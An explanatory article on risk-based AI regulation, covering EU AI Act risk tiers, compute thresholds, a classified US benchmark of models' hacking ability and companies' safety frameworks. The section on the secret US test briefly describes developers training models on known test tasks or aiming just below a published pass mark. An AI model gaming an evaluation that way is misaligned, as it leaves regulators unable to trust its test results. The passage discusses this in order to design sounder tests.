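# Risk-based and adaptive regulation of AI: thresholds, safety benchmarks, standards and testing

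## What risk-based regulation is and why AI strains it

Risk-based regulation scales duties and oversight to the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, inspectors visit chemical plants far more often than stationery shops, and heart valve makers must provide more proof of safety than desk lamp makers. Governments regulated food, pollution, workplaces and banks this way well before they applied the approach to artificial intelligence (AI). The leading example in AI law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, whose tiers range from outright bans to almost no duties. Because AI changes quickly, lawmakers and scholars often pair risk-based regulation with adaptive (or dynamic) regulation, which includes planned ways to collect evidence and revise its own rules.

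### Risk and its arithmetic

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. Exposure is the extent to which people, or things they value, are within its reach. Risk combines how likely the harm is (likelihood) with how bad it would be (severity) for whoever is exposed. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean to show the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is the same hazard for everyone, but crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat and a small one in a large liner. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes in its guidance on *COMAH Safety Reports* that identical hazardous installations in different places have the same hazard but different consequences. An AI model that can find security holes in software is also a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use it, what safeguards are in place and how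 well its targets can defend themselves.

The usual way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × severity

Where several accidents are possible, the analyst multiplies each one's probability by its severity and adds up the results. The multiplication hides the difference between a rare, severe accident and a likelier, milder one. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 units of harm and a 1 in 10 chance of 100 units both give 10. Kaplan and Garrick thought the formula misleading for this reason. They preferred to define risk as a full list of scenarios (s), each with its own probability (p) and damage (x), written R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. Expected harm is only the average of that list. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes risk as a probability distribution over outcomes.

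Regulators do treat the two cases differently. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. For 50 deaths, that limit equals about one expected death per century. A workforce of 1,000 that loses one member per century to scattered accidents has the same expected toll, but each worker's annual risk is 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of HSE's limit for workers. SATW, the Swiss academy of engineering sciences, likewise observes that many people consider simply multiplying probability by damage unsuitable for rare and very damaging events, such as nuclear accidents.

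A more basic difficulty is that rare events happen too seldom for regulators to estimate their probability by counting cases. A food inspectorate sees enough cases of poisoning to estimate how often a dirty kitchen causes one. For an accident that has never happened, the probability in the formula is a judgement, and the list of scenarios may omit the one that matters most. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category for everything the analyst had not thought of and assigning it a probability from whatever evidence there was. This acknowledges the gap but does not supply the missing evidence. Most of the gravest harms that people fear from AI are rare or unprecedented events of this kind.

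### Risk-based regulation before AI

The approach became general policy in the United Kingdom after the Hampton Review, which the Chancellor of the Exchequer had commissioned to cut the cost of inspections. *Reducing administrative burdens* (Hampton, 2005) looked at 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together carried out more than 3 million inspections a year. Many of these made little sense. The Environment Agency, for example, was sending inspectors to a pet cemetery eight times a year. Local trading standards officers reached only 60 per cent of the premises they had classed as high-risk, yet made more than 70,000 inspections of low-risk ones in the same year. Hampton recommended that no inspection take place without a reason, and estimated that regulators could do without about a million of them. He also wanted risk assessment to be "dynamic, not static", and always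 to include a few random inspections, which can show a regulator that its risk scores are wrong.

Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving priorities*, describe risk-based regulation as a central tenet of British regulatory policy since the Hampton review, and a key element of policy at the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, and in many of its member countries. The approach had already failed seriously in the financial crisis of 2007–9, when the British banking system collapsed even though its supervisors were among the best-known practitioners of risk-based regulation. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, concluded that supervisors had to look beyond the individual firm and consider both the risks a bank faced from the wider economy and those it posed to the rest of the financial system.

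Black and Baldwin's larger argument was that risk scores are less useful than regulators hope. They divided a regulator's work into five tasks: detecting bad behaviour, developing a response, enforcing it, assessing whether it worked, and modifying it. A score helps with detection but is little help in choosing a response, as they showed with two invented companies. Millco poses 80 units of risk, and £5,000 of enforcement reduces that to 20. Scatterco poses 90 units, but it is disorganised and spread over many sites, so the same £5,000 only reduces its risk to 70. A regulator that always targets the highest score would spend the money on Scatterco and achieve a third of the risk reduction it could have had. But a regulator that lowered Scatterco's score because the firm was hard to influence would be rewarding resistance. Black and Baldwin advised assessing a firm's risk separately from how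 easily it can be influenced, so that the choice between the two stays visible.

### The turn to AI, and the alternatives

Legislators mostly chose risk-based regulation for AI, though they had other options. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, traced it through the draft AI Act, Singapore's voluntary framework and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST.

Uniform rules put the same duty on everyone. They are simple to state and leave little to argue about, but they can subject a low-risk site such as a pet cemetery to eight inspections a year. Bans suit the few cases where no control can be trusted. HSE's examples include 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen to which exposure is very hard to control because it passes straight from solid to vapour. A ban also gives up the benefits of what it prohibits. Liability leaves people free to act and makes them pay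 for the damage afterwards. It needs an injured person who can prove what caused the injury, and Kaminski points out that AI harms are often spread over many people, hard to trace to a cause, or still in the future.

Kaminski nonetheless criticizes the turn to risk regulation. Choosing it, she argues, already assumes that society will use the technology and only needs to make minor fixes. It also works badly for harms to dignity, privacy or equality, which nobody can sensibly quantify. She would have regulators add elements of precaution and liability, and the AI Act's outright bans are a partial step in that direction. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, reports the scholarly criticism that the Act, although risk-based, classifies a system mainly by whether its purpose appears on a list, without measuring the probability or severity of harm in context.

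### What is different about AI

Part of the reason is that the most important AI products have no single use. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and other firms can build it into many products. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) compares such models to infrastructure and notes that their spread across sectors complicates evaluation, oversight and the assignment of responsibility. In the formula, exposure and severity both depend on the use, and the developer cannot know every use at release. A regulator that looks only at the model therefore has to guess at its uses, but looking only at the uses may miss a dangerous ability that they all share.

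AI capabilities also change faster than laws do, which scholars of technology call the pacing problem. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. Most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, but negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. According to Dhiman, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. An ability that only a few companies could offer when a bill was drafted may therefore be available on private computers long before the bill's duties apply. The sources of progress also change. Much of the recent gain has come from further training after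 the main training run and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, so a rule based on the size of the main run can miss it.

Developers of closed models can see the training data, the internal tests and the model itself, while outsiders may only be able to send it requests. Other industries have the same imbalance of evidence, but their regulators have settled what the company must prove. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. American nuclear operators must show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the regulator inspects them regularly. In AI, Behrens and Özcan found mainly self-governance, with loosely defined danger levels and responses. They wrote before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so the gap is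 narrower now. Governments also have classified intelligence about likely attackers that companies lack, so neither side can assess the risk alone.

### The Collingridge dilemma

This timing problem reflects an older one, the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. He wrote in 1980 that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive because firms, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist interference with it. Regulators can also lose control of an AI model more directly, because nobody can recall the copies of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, once a developer has published them.

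The dilemma does not make all control of technology hopeless, as a strict reading would imply. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of experience and finds several kinds of case that went well. In some, the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, as when a novel engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. In others, such as civil aviation and nuclear power, the accident pathways were too complex to analyse fully, but competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities or highly standardised designs, and engineers could build in layers of protection. The hard cases involve newly discovered ways of doing harm, risks that depend on how people and politicians react, or capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined.

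General-purpose AI fits the description of the hard cases fairly well. It resembles aviation in one way, because a small number of companies train the most capable models and a regulator can find them. The regulator loses that advantage once a model's weights are public, which is an argument for doing the strictest checks before release.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. He favoured governance that adapts to new evidence, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) recounts. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends much the same approach for AI: acting on the best evidence available, stating the uncertainties, watching the outcomes and revising the controls.

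### From sorting to revision

Acting on that advice takes more than a list of risky systems. A complete framework has seven steps:

1. Sort systems by the harm they could do.
2. Set duties for each class.
3. Specify, in technical detail, what meeting a duty involves.
4. Test the system against the specification.
5. Verify the results, through someone in a position to object.
6. Monitor what happens once people use the system.
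7. Revise the classes, duties and tests accordingly.

A gap in one part of risk-based regulation can waste the work done in the others. Britain's trading standards officers sorted premises well by risk, but inspections did not follow those ratings. The financial supervisors monitored banks one at a time and so missed where the risk was.

### Benchmark, protocol and standard

The middle steps depend on three kinds of document that people often confuse. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models on some safety property. A testing protocol is a written procedure that sets out who runs a test, what they examine, what access they have and how they judge the results. A technical standard is an agreed document, usually from a standards body, that specifies requirements or methods.

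Car crash tests have all three. Euro NCAP, which awards new cars in Europe up to five stars, works like a benchmark because every car takes the same tests and is scored on the same points table. In the 2026 scheme, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, frontal impact carries 40 of the 100 points for crash protection, side impact 35 and rear impact 5. Each star level also requires a minimum score in each of four stages, so a car with a weak body cannot make up for it with good electronics.

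The points would mean little if each laboratory crashed cars in its own way, so Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact* (2026) sets a common test. It specifies the dummies, from a small adult to a large one and two sizes of child, and the moving barrier the car must hit. It uses SAE J211, a technical standard from an engineering standards body, for the signs of the sensor readings, so that a plus means the same thing everywhere. J211 makes the measurements comparable but does not set the criteria for a safe car.

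None of the three is automatically law. The Euro NCAP rating is voluntary, whereas speed assistance, which warns drivers about the limit, has been compulsory in the EU for new vehicle types since 2022. Voluntary ratings and legal requirements can overlap. In *Euro NCAP* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council welcomed the programme's decision to check on real roads whether those compulsory systems read speed limits correctly. Ratings and requirements can also differ. For 23 years Euro NCAP used a frontal crash test based on the one in regulation. Just Auto reported that it then replaced this with a test in which the car and barrier both move, and which also assesses how the car's front end contributes to injuries in the collision.

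 The 2026 protocols changed the tests again, so a five-star rating from 2025 and one from 2026 do not measure quite the same thing.

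## Risk tiers based on how an AI system is used

The EU AI Act sorts most AI systems by what people use them for. Face-matching software at a border gate stays out of the strict tiers if it only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. If it also searches a police database for that face, it becomes high-risk. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows the tiers as a pyramid, with prohibited practices at the top, then high-risk systems, then systems with transparency duties, and everything else at the base.

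The provider, the organisation that develops a system and brings it to market, decides which risk tier it belongs in. The provider also has more duties than the deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work.

### Starting from the intended purpose

Classification starts with a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives providers a good deal of control over their own tier, so the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limits that control. A provider that excludes high-risk uses in its terms of service cannot rely on that exclusion if its examples or marketing promote those uses.

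These guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The draft appeared on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, still expects national authorities to start from the guidelines.

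### Prohibited practices

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act bans. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
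- emotion recognition in workplaces and education
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, such as religion
- live remote biometric identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions

The ninth prohibition, in effect since 2 December 2026, covers AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online guide to the law, puts the maximum fine for a prohibited practice at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

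Several banned uses are similar to uses classed as high-risk. For example, a shop may not use AI to infer its employees' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. It may use AI to infer its customers' emotions if data protection law allows, but that system is classed as high-risk.

The ban on sexual images works differently from the others. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added it. The ban covers generators that a provider intends for such images. It also covers any generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them, if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. One image generator can therefore be banned while another with the same stated purpose is not, because only the second has working filters.

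### Two routes into the high-risk class

One way an AI system can qualify as high-risk is under EU product safety law. The system must be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I. That law must also require an outside body to carry out the conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets legal requirements. AI in a surgical robot is a typical case.

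The Omnibus narrowed this route. The old definition of a safety component was unclear, and the European Parliament and Council thought it could make too many systems high-risk. Under the new approach, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that only makes a regulated product more convenient or efficient does not count. The Omnibus also removed almost all machinery from this route. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the Commission must instead write the relevant AI requirements into machinery law, to apply from August 2028.

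The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The system must match a specific use on the list, not just fall within one of these areas. Listed uses include evaluating what students have learned and helping officials examine asylum applications.

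The list includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but not a company's. It also includes several police uses, but those entries don't cover an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering, because the firm acts on its own behalf.

The European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that high-risk systems must meet, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by requiring someone to approve each output.

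### The exemption for listed uses

A provider whose system matches a listed use can still take it out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk. To do so, the provider must show that the system is intended to do at least one of four things:

1. Perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group.
2. Improve the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by pointing out contradictions in it.
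3. Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
4. Prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

According to the European Commission, these conditions alone determine whether a system is exempt, with no separate assessment of its actual risk. Much depends on whether the AI makes a value judgement. Software that files visa documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates can qualify, but not if it also labels documents as useful or less useful.

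Systems that profile people never qualify. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. A provider also can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into modules that look harmless. The draft guidelines treat modules that jointly influence a decision as one system, and apply the same rule to AI agents that work together.

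The provider itself assesses whether its system is high-risk. It must write down its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and give authorities the assessment if they ask for it. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the European Parliament and Council kept a shorter version, calling it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk duties.

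### Transparency duties and everything else

Transparency duties depend on what a system does and can also apply to high-risk systems. Since 2 August 2026, providers of chatbots have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and deployers have had to disclose deepfakes. The Watcher Post's *AI Act, al via le linee guida sulla trasparenza* (2026) reported in late July that the Commission had just published guidelines on these duties, which left firms little time to read them. Providers of content generators already on the market had until 2 December to mark the output as artificial.

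Providers and deployers of all other systems, such as spam filters and computer opponents in video games, have no duties specific to this tier. They still have a general duty to support their staff in learning about AI. Before the Omnibus softened this duty, they had to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI.

### A CV-screening tool, from classification to duties

Suppose a company sells software that compares CVs with a job description, scores each applicant and shows the recruiter the top five. None of the nine bans covers it, and it is not part of a regulated product, but it falls under the employment category in Annex III because it filters applications and evaluates candidates. The exemption does not apply because the tool profiles people to rank them. The European Commission gives a nearly identical tool as an example of a high-risk system, even though recruiters can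 overrule its rankings.

From December 2027, after a postponement, the provider of such a tool must:

- manage risks throughout the tool's life, including the risk that it marks down women or people with disabilities
- check that the training and test data are suitable and look for bias in them, since old hiring records may reflect old prejudices
- write technical documentation and make the tool keep automatic logs
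- give employers instructions that state how accurate the tool is and where it fails
- design the tool so that a recruiter can understand, overrule and stop it
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- run a quality management system, which smaller firms may simplify
- complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the tool
- monitor the tool after sale, correct faults and report serious incidents

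For a hiring tool, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself.

The employer must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool. A public employer has to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the tool. Rejected applicants can ask the employer to explain the tool's part in the decision, and can complain to an authority. Eduverse gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for most breaches by providers or deployers.

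Small changes to the product can move it to another tier:

| Version of the tool | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and ranks applicants | High-risk | It evaluates and profiles candidates |
| Organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt, but the provider must document and register it | It does not evaluate anyone |
| Suggests changes to a candidate's own CV and shows them only to the candidate | Outside Annex III | The candidate controls it, outside the selection process |
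| Reads applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews | Prohibited | The workplace ban extends to recruitment |

The ranking tool and the searchable database are more alike than the table suggests. The European Commission also classes a tool as high-risk if it searches CV databases by criteria such as years of experience and produces a shortlist. A recruiter who searches the exempt database by the same criteria might get much the same names. The legal ground for exempting the database is also unclear, because the draft describes the database's work as a narrow procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory tasks.

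### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also starts from a list. Its strict class, "high-impact" AI, covers systems that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in areas such as healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and lending. The CV ranker would probably fall into this class. Companies must manage the risks of such systems, explain their results as far as technically feasible, protect users, have people supervise the systems and keep records.

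A Korean company that is unsure how its AI system is classified can ask the science ministry to confirm the class, whereas an EU provider can ask for advice but must classify its system itself. The Korean law has no tier of banned uses, and its largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government announced a grace period of at least a year on fines, so there is little evidence yet of how firms behave under threat of a penalty.

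The version of Colorado's AI Act that the governor signed in May 2024 set strict rules for systems that were a substantial factor in a "consequential decision" about a person's education, job, finances, government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services. It dealt with one kind of harm, unlawful discrimination. It required deployers to assess a system's impact, tell people they were using it, give reasons for adverse decisions and offer an appeal. It exempted many employers with fewer than 50 staff from some of these duties, a larger concession than any the EU AI Act makes based on size.

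Colorado's governor signed the state's AI law expecting legislators to revise it, but in 2025 they could agree only to delay its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026, before any of the law's duties applied, the AI company xAI sued to block it, partly on free-speech grounds. Business groups called the law vague and costly. Consumer groups supported it but wanted a more precise definition of "narrow procedural tasks", which it exempted in the same words as the EU law.

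### Objections to sorting by use

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Martin Ebers faults the AI Act for not properly weighing risks against benefits, and agrees with critics that it classifies systems by list without measuring their risk. The exemption supports his point, because it has the provider check four conditions but never estimate the risk. A bakery using AI to choose one assistant from six applicants and an agency using it to filter a million people can both be using a high-risk system, though the expected harm is very different.

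The main defence of lists is that they give firms legal certainty. A start-up can check Annex III before it writes any code. If its tier depended on the probability of harm, it would have to guess that probability and would have a reason to guess low. This is a good argument for clear cases such as consumer credit scoring, but a weaker one for borderline cases. The Commission's draft explanation of Annex III is more than 140 pages long and still leaves cases like the CV database uncertain.

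Lists can also change. The European Commission says it reviews Annex III yearly and can add, modify or remove uses by delegated act, a legal act that changes specified parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. Measured risk plays some part, since a new use must pose at least as much risk as those already on the list. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so adding a dangerous use in any other area would require new legislation.

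Kaminski objects that risk regulation suits quantifiable harms better than injuries to rights, and this objection applies directly to the CV ranker. If the tool rejects a qualified applicant because of a disability, its accuracy for everyone else does not make the rejection less wrong. A risk management process can easily treat the injury as an error rate to reduce to an acceptable level. The right to an explanation partly answers this objection, but applicants have to know to ask for the explanation, and they get it only after the decision.

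Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, doubts that anyone can list the harms in advance. In Paz's view, harm emerges from interactions among AI systems, institutions and markets, and the rules also change how firms behave. A system that is low-risk on its own may cause harm as part of a longer chain of decisions. Firms may also split or relabel products to avoid a category, which increases compliance but moves the harm elsewhere.

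The Commission's approach to combined systems addresses the simplest form of evasion, in which one firm splits up one product, but not harm that arises from interactions between firms. If most employers in a city bought the same CV ranker, an applicant whom it underrated might never get an interview, even if every employer complied with the law. Paz recommends mapping such interactions, simulating rules before adopting them and revising them afterwards. This advice is useful to a regulator reviewing the list, but a firm still needs to know which duties it has today. The prediction about evasion is also untested for the high-risk duties, because they do not yet apply.

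Other critics think those duties are too heavy. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains of overregulation and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". She is mostly right about the changes for the CV ranker, because its provider gained time and a few simplifications but still has the main duties. Machinery makers, however, got more substantial relief.

It is harder to judge whether the duties are excessive. The European Parliament and Council conceded that compliance had proved a heavier burden than expected, but blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. The duties might still be unaffordable with the standards in place, and there will be no evidence on this until firms have worked with those standards.

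Use-based tiers are hardest to apply to a system with no particular use. An employer can paste a hundred CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for the best five. Under the draft guidelines, the chatbot counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. If the provider does exclude them, an employer that repurposes the chatbot to rank applicants may take on a provider's duties, including producing technical documentation for a system it did not build. Either way, the classification covers the use. The AI Act has separate rules for the underlying model, based on its capabilities.

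## Thresholds based on computing power and capability

A threshold is a measured level above which duties apply. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) to train falls into the strictest class for such models unless its provider can show that it should not. Other thresholds are based on tests of what a model can do. AI companies wrote some of these for themselves, and those are not in any law.

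### Why lawmakers count computation

Lawmakers worry about capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at designing pathogens. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, and testing it afterwards takes experts and time. Training computation, or compute, is a convenient substitute. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Developers know the amount in advance because they have to buy or rent the chips, and an auditor can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran.

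A compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations also spares small developers. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 6.9 million hours to reach it, so 10,000 such chips would take 29 days. At $2 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments, so a university laboratory is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident.

For a standard language model, developers estimate training compute with a short formula:

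C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

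C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is 3.6 times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law on frontier models. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, was about this size. Before training starts, the developer can calculate that such a model will pass the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and California's after about 42 trillion.

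The formula is less useful for more complicated training. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so N must count only the active ones. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, needs 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. The formula also leaves out fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Under the AI Act's preamble, both count towards the total if they are meant to improve the model before deployment, so a provider near the threshold has to track more than the computation in its main training run. Computation used after release to work longer on a user's question does not count.

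### Article 51 and systemic risk

Article 51 of the EU AI Act places a general-purpose model in the "systemic risk" class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can use indicators and benchmarks to establish that a model has these capabilities, but the Act presumes them for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

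A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, with regard to the criteria in Annex XIII:

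- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, which may include biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and how well it learns new tasks
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
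- the number of registered end users

The last two criteria concern how many people depend on a model, whatever its abilities. A mediocre model built into the products of ten thousand companies could cause widespread trouble if it failed, and nobody could predict that risk from its training compute. The Commission could also designate the trillion-parameter model above if it turned out to be as capable as models trained with far more compute.

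Providers in the class must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and guard against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

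### A fixed number and a moving frontier

Hardly any models had used 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute when EU legislators chose that threshold in 2023. At least a dozen have now, and probably several dozen. *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026) counted more than 30, but a month earlier Tech Jacks Solutions had reported 12 "notable" models. It attributed both figures to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute. The restriction to "notable" models may explain part of the gap. Any count also includes estimates, because leading companies often keep their compute secret. One outside guess puts Anthropic's Mythos model at around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

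Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. He reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act, and add benchmarks and indicators, when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary.

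It is less clear whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which become more capable every few months. On this reading, the Commission should raise the threshold, or it will increasingly cover models that are no longer near the frontier. But a competitor's release of a better model does not reduce the risk from an older one, which may still be able to help someone build a weapon.

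Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose that each year they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds. After three years, a developer could match an old 10²⁵ FLOP model with 27 times less compute, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A single threshold cannot both rise with the frontier and fall with the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability. Legislators would have to decide whether the class is meant to cover frontier models or any model with that ability, and Article 51 leaves that partly open.

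The Commission has been studying alternatives to the compute threshold. In October 2025 its Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts to inform its work on general-purpose models. One examined compute thresholds, while others proposed ways to identify high-impact capabilities and considered a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk. Later work may be narrower. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list. A revised number would help providers in the short term, but it would start to go out of date immediately, so the work on criteria seems more valuable.

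### A classified test of hacking ability

The United States has also used a compute threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reporting for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, relies instead on measured capability in one field, cyber operations.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process. They also had to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials.

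Developers can take part in three ways. They can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, which may be some time before its public release. They can also help choose those partners, which might be power companies or banks that want to find their weaknesses before attackers do.

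All of this is voluntary. The order expressly bars using the section to require a licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. A White House official said that the framework was complete by its August deadline and that talks on next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

Voluntary access has gaps. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. However, developers may not feel entirely free to refuse, because the government has other ways to press them. The same report notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to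 a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Another complaint is that the NSA has too much control over a standard that outsiders cannot see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. The order concentrates power a little less than this suggests, since three agencies share the job of developing the benchmark. But all three are part of the government, and a developer that thinks its model was wrongly classified has no published criteria to cite.

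There are good reasons to keep at least the test itself secret. If the tasks were public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would mean less. The tasks might also show attackers which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous, or reveal unpatched software flaws.

These reasons apply much more strongly to the tasks than to the rest of the process. School examiners keep their questions secret until the exam, but they publish the syllabus and explain how they mark. The NSA could likewise describe the kinds of ability it tests, the access it needs and how a developer can challenge a result. Whether to publish the exact pass mark is harder to decide, because a developer that knew it could aim to score just below it.

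The Federation of American Scientists suggests a way to check the test without publishing it. Federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would assess the evaluations, and cleared officials would keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The extra step would take time, which matters when the whole window is 30 days. The assessors would also depend on the defence department for their contracts, so they would be only partly independent of the government. This would still be better than having no outside check.

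### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Most capability thresholds in AI are a form of the self-governance that Behrens and Özcan described. Developers set them in safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which risks a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. One of the first was Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the policy paired capability levels with required safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Such frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

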